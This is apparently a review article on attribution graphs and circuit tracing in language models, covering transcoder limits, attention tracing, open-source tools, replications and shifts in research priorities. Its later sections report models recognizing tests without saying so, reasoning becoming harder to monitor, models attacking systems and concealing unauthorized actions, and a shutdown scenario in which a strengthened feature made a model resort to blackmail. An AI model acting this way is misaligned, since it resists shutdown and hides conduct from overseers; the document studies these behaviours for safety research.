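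*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested how closely published transcoders for three Gemma 3 models matched the Jacobians of the original MLPs. In late layers, the transcoders matched less well than a sparse set of the model's own neurons, with cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 lower. Nearly all of the match they did achieve came from features that closely resembled single neurons.

### Why interventions prove less than they seem to

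Interventions in the original model are the main way to address these concerns, but they are a weaker check than their successes suggest. Clamping guarantees the direct effects inside the patched layers, so only effects in later layers test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues say a prediction can fail there because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm a direct effect, or because an indirect chain doesn't exist in the original model.

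Testing a feature over the range of layers where its effect is largest shows that it can matter somewhere, but a fully accurate graph would predict its effect at every layer. Pushing a feature strongly to negative values is also a problem, because its activation is never negative in normal use and the response may reveal little about the model's ordinary behavior.

It is difficult to test features one at a time and at their natural strength. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single CLT feature usually had no effect, and attributed this to redundancy among features. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect. Researchers therefore usually change whole groups of features, but a successful group test leaves the many individual edges inside the graph untested.

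Lindsey and colleagues emphasize changes in the model's actual output, which is a fair answer to the problem that fixed arithmetic guarantees some effects inside the patched layers. That arithmetic can't be the whole reason Haiku names Sacramento after researchers replace its Texas features with California ones. But the choice of layers and the unnatural strength of the interventions also affect the output. A changed answer is therefore strong evidence that a group of features can control the output, but weaker evidence that the model normally reaches its answer by the path in the graph.

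### The attention gap and its repair

Because the original graphs take attention patterns as given, they show what information moved between words but not why. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model picked out that word, which is the interesting part. Older methods had already explained this kind of repetition in small models.

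The same gap appears when Haiku has to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph connects the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless".

Kamath and colleagues addressed this by breaking down the score that determines how much one position draws on another. Before the final normalization, an attention head's score is

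score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the position doing the looking (the query), x_k is the stream at the position it may draw on (the key), and W is a fixed matrix for that head. If each stream is a sum of features, with activations a_i and b_j and vectors v_i and v_j, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Each pair shows which feature at the query combined with which feature at the key to raise or lower attention. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. There are too many possible routes through the heads between distant layers to count, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and traced one layer at a time. With this method, effects through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied,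 a problem that transcoders had solved.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method found one set of heads that marked "Sally" as an aunt's name and another that attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped the second set from matching on aunt-or-uncle features, Haiku predicted generic aunt names. In the multiple-choice question, certain heads attended to the option with "correct answer" features, and moving these features to another option shifted the answer. The method did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the relevant inputs.

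The new graphs also revealed a mechanism the researchers had not expected. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads responded if the color and the fruit matched, and others if they clashed. Haiku did not seem to recall the fruit's color and compare it with the one stated. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

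Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) used the method to study how Haiku withholds information. Haiku correctly answered all 129 of the two-option questions they wrote. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as random guessing.

The model still seemed to represent the right answer, because in 93% of cases its "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. But the heads that normally select that option no longer attended to it reliably. A feature for refusing a request and offering something else interacted with features for harmful content, which lowered attention to the correct answer. Suppressing that one feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when the researchers changed only its effect on attention in some middle layers.

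This result is stronger than most of the single-prompt cases because it covers a whole dataset, but the explanation is still incomplete. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct answer did not reliably restore accuracy, and strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy only to 81%. Goel and colleagues also found unexplained error terms interacting with the refusal feature, and they present the work as preliminary.

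Positions also compete for a head's attention, so a full explanation must cover why the head did not attend to other positions. Kamath and colleagues could find such effects only by manual inspection. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers another way to divide attention scores among features and also measures how much of each score remains unexplained.

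### Other blind spots

Error nodes can hide the crucial part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software with many of the letters scrambled, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The CLT had seen little text of this kind in training. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

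The graphs also normally leave out inactive features. Haiku's invented answers depend on "can't answer" features being off, and a graph of an invented answer would not show what turned them off. The researchers found that circuit by comparing the Jordan and Batkin prompts, which requires some idea in advance of what to compare.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that inactive features also matter for predicting interventions. It examined graphs built from autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. The graphs predicted the results of interventions far better when the calculation tracked all the later features, including the inactive ones, and reselected the active set after the intervention.

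Features can also be too specific. For example, no single feature covered all twelve "during" prompts. Features became more specific as the CLT grew, so a larger CLT captures more of the model but splits it into smaller pieces. A related problem is absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one. The general feature might then cover only US cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

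Feature labels can miss distinctions that affect the output. A May 2026 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two features that both seemed to be about blue. Only one changed the model's answer from "blue" to "red" when the researchers suppressed it. The other turned out to represent red, green and blue as a group.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave a satisfying account of about one prompt in four. This is a subjective judgment, which they say is hard to quantify precisely. Even in the successful cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

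The published cases are also a biased sample. The researchers favored prompts where attention was not central to how the model reached its answer, so the results may make Haiku's computation look more like a chain of concepts than it usually is.

Anthropic's researchers are optimistic about using methods like this to check models for deception or hidden goals, but they warn against relying on the current one in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The method could easily miss the computation that matters, so finding no problem would be only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and an audit would detect the danger one time in four, with no false alarms. A clean result would lower that chance only to about 8%.

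## Results by other groups and the later course of the program

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the Haiku case studies, because the company has not released the model's weights or its CLT. On 29 May 2025, however, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library that builds attribution graphs for models with public weights. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it through the Anthropic Fellows program, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research, the organisation behind the interpretability website Neuronpedia, built a version that runs in a web browser.

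### The open tools

A user chooses a model and types a prompt, and the library displays the pruned graph in the same interface as the original papers. The user can then label features, group them into supernodes and run interventions. The smallest models run on free cloud hardware, and the browser version needs no special hardware.

By May 2026, Hanna and colleagues listed transcoders for these models (B stands for billions of parameters and M for millions):

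| Model | Developer | Sizes | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Google | 2B | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen-3 | Alibaba | 0.6B to 14B | Yes | No |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 270M to 27B | Yes | No |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | 20B | No | Yes |

Most of the open graphs therefore use a different kind of transcoder from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) used on Haiku. A large part of the reason is the compute needed to train CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for the 2B version of Gemma 2, and about 18 times as long for the 9B version. The larger of the two open CLTs for Gemma 2 has 2.5 million features, while Haiku's largest has 30 million.

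The default intervention also differs. Anthropic's papers mostly used constrained patching, while circuit-tracer uses the looser iterative patching unless the user chooses otherwise, according to Hanna and colleagues. Effect strengths in the two setups are not directly comparable.

At first the library treated attention patterns as fixed, as the original method did. In 2026 Neuronpedia added a separate tool from OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University. This tool's graphs also trace attention.

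Other groups wrote their own versions. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, released a library called Attribute, and the interpretability company Goodfire built one for internal use. In August 2025, researchers from both groups, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Decode Research pooled their results in a report, *The Circuits Research Landscape*. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues counted more than 7,000 graphs that people had generated on Neuronpedia.

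The joint report compared many transcoder designs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using 260 prompts. CLTs generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, though the gap was not dramatic. The scores don't settle which kind is more faithful to the model, because a CLT that skips steps the model actually takes has shorter paths and therefore a better score.

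The researchers trained a set of per-layer transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. This reduced the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions (0 means identical) from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score, which is higher when graphs depend less on errors, fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### What recurred in open models

The two-step answer about Dallas recurred most clearly. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". As in Haiku, shortcut paths also led straight from Dallas to Austin. Gemma 2 2B is weaker than Haiku, so the mechanism does not seem to require a model as capable as Haiku.

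This replication is only partly independent, because Ameisen and Lindsey helped develop the library and the method is the same. Any bias that transcoders share would therefore appear in both models. Graphs made without transcoders are a better check. Researchers have traced circuits through a model's own MLP neurons and found small sets of neurons that carried individual steps of the reasoning on the same kind of question about cities, states and capitals. In a test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behavior.

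Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* only partly replicated the planning result in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Planning was more common in the larger models. For example, a model that planned to write "accountant" had features for that word that made it write "an" instead of "a" first. In rhyming couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Haiku's "rabbit" features, which influenced words well before the end of the line, may therefore reflect an ability that smaller models mostly lack. The difference could also come from the Qwen-3 study's use of per-layer transcoders.

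The features behind rhyming looked messier in open models than in the Haiku example. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seemed to use features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", and some for "-ent" itself. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the models combine several rough rules or whether the transcoder had split one rule into pieces.

Some of the new results concern behavior that the Haiku papers did not cover. The joint report describes a study by Hanna and Mueller of how Llama 3.2 1B reads ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The file may be what the suspect changed, as in "Because the suspect changed the file, he was arrested", or it may begin a new clause, as in "Because the suspect changed the file was discarded". The model had features that marked the end of a clause and the subject of a sentence, and altering these features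 changed how it continued the fragment.

Goodfire tested the method on a behavior that researchers had already explained by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 has to continue with a number above 11. The CLT found relevant features without any special preparation. One was active only for years ending in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the year, which is often wrong but better than chance. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use here.

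This account differs from the earlier one of the same behavior mainly because many of the features respond to such narrow ranges of years. Goodfire's researchers suggest that training for sparsity encourages transcoders to divide a computation this way, and that comparing graphs for many years might recover the general mechanism. The test is useful because its result can be compared with an earlier account, which is not possible for most of the Haiku findings.

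Outside researchers still cannot examine the features behind several of those findings, including the false answer about Karpathy, the refusal to combine bleach and ammonia, and the model with a hidden goal. They can look for similar circuits in open chat models, including the chat versions of Gemma 3, but failing to find them would not refute the original results, which Anthropic claimed only for Haiku.

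### Curves cut into features

Later work has also raised doubts about whether a feature is always the right unit of analysis. Lindsey and colleagues warn in the joint report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Transcoders are trained to preserve information, but not the model's geometric arrangement of it.

An attribution graph can correctly predict what a model does on one sum and still miss the rule that covers all sums. Kantamneni and another researcher found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix, a coil-shaped curve, and add them using operations similar to trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show lookup-table features but no helix.

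*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a related case in Haiku itself. To break lines correctly in text with a fixed line width, the model must add up the lengths of tokens, because it receives tokens rather than individual characters. The researchers found that it represents the running character count as a position along a curve. Individual features each cover a stretch of that curve, much as "place cells" in an animal's brain each respond to a particular location. Attention heads then twist the curve, which lets the model estimate how much room is left on the line. Interventions supported this account, and the researchers also found character sequences that disrupted the count.

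Each feature in this case does track something, but the boundaries between features come partly from the tool. For example, when a line has reached 42 characters, a graph might show a feature for counts around 42 leading to a later one for "not much room left". The general operation works the same way at 30 or 60 characters, and it is easier to see from the shape of the curve. The researchers needed both views because they found the curve through the features and then used it to explain them.

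Each attribution graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but cannot directly show how it adds numbers in general. Two possible remedies are to merge the graphs of many prompts and to study the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt.

The second approach is difficult because the model passes so many features through the residual stream that some weights link unrelated features. In Haiku, many weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied this problem in a one-layer transformer. They scored each weight by how much it affected the model's output and by whether the effect helped or harmed its predictions. The aim is to remove the useless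 weights and read the rest somewhat like a computer program. This is basic research, since a one-layer model is much simpler than Haiku.

### The dispute over value

By late 2025 researchers were also debating whether this kind of detail was worth the effort. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They advise researchers to start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose one where they have an advantage over others, and measure progress by experiment. The team believed that this approach had already proved more promising. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recommended tasks on current models that stand in for critical safety problems and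 have testable results.

Their main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model might have become better behaved, or it might have recognized that it was being tested. To find out which, Lindsey's team used steering, changing the model's internal activity to suppress the idea that it was in a test. Steering requires a direction in the residual stream that represents the idea, but not a graph of how the model arrived at it.

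The argument for graphs is that they help when nobody knows what to look for. A simple tool such as a linear probe, which checks for one chosen concept, can only test a hypothesis that someone already has. The joint report of August 2025 argues that mechanisms inside models are often hard to guess, so researchers also need a method that finds candidates without a prior hypothesis. Nanda co-authored that report too, and the two positions overlap. The report recommends following up a graph with probes and other targeted experiments, and it also lists easier ways to get ideas, such as reading a model's written reasoning or observing its behavior on well-chosen prompts.

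The Haiku studies give the argument some support, because the rhyme planning surprised the researchers and the parallel paths for addition seem hard to guess. The hidden-goal study supports it less, because the researchers knew the goal in advance.

The two sides disagree mostly about how often safety work needs such a detailed explanation. Lindsey and colleagues raised this question themselves and proposed a way to answer it. Researchers could train models with secret knowledge or goals, give investigators different tools, and measure how long investigators take to find the right explanation with each tool. The results would be better evidence of the value of attribution graphs than another striking example.

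One commenter on the DeepMind post complained more broadly that much of AI safety research does not aim at anything that could solve misalignment. The commenter later clarified that pragmatic interpretability was not the main target of the complaint, though it could fail in the same way.

In Goodfire's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early and may not need a trained stand-in at all. From a preliminary audit of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job, often with small related ones, and that about 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

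If this is right, researchers could trace circuits in the model's own parts, without reconstruction errors or doubts about whether a transcoder follows the same steps as the model. Cammarata presents the claim as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job and how much weight weak activity gets. They also measure whether people can label neurons, and labels alone do not explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

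### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's own team also changed direction. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had turned mainly to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey added that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while methods that translate internal activity into text were making good progress.

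One of Lindsey's reasons for the urgency is that models increasingly think without writing their thoughts down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, reading what a model writes will catch fewer problems, and developers will have to inspect its internal activity directly.

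Another reason is that investigators now have more misbehavior to explain. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its situation led to the decision.

These reasons concern the needs of safety work and the difficulty of explaining a model completely. They don't imply that the 2025 findings were wrong. Haiku's Texas features can lead to "Austin" even if no one explains the rest of the model. The change does make the original goal look more distant, and it fits the limits that Lindsey and colleagues reported from the start.

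Two newer tools can do part of the work of circuit tracing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first turns a vector from the residual stream into a written description, and the second uses only that description to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about what the model represents.

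The researchers used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents given these descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is close to the kind of test the joint report had called for.

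The method shares a weakness with transcoders. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

The second tool, the Jacobian lens, is simpler. It measures how small changes at a given layer affect later activity, then averages this over many positions in many texts to get one matrix for each layer. Multiplying the residual stream by that matrix gives a list of words for the concepts the model represents at that point. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates – October 2026*, modified the method to group similar activity before averaging, then discard the groups that gave poor results. In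 their tests, the new version better revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

Both tools are easier to read than an attribution graph, but they show less of the computation. On the Dallas prompt, for example, a lens might show the word "Texas" at a middle layer, but not that the Dallas features put it there or how much of the answer came from the shortcut. To learn that, researchers still need interventions or some account of the connections between features.

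Anthropic's team continued to study such connections while its priorities were changing. In May 2026, Goel and colleagues tested whether the connections help identify features that affect a model's answer. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.446 when given the usual descriptions. Adding a list of the later features that each one connects to modestly improved the score to 0.355.

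The researchers also applied the idea to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on it, while the others led to features for discussing it. The model resorted to blackmail when the researchers strengthened that feature, but not when they strengthened any of the others.
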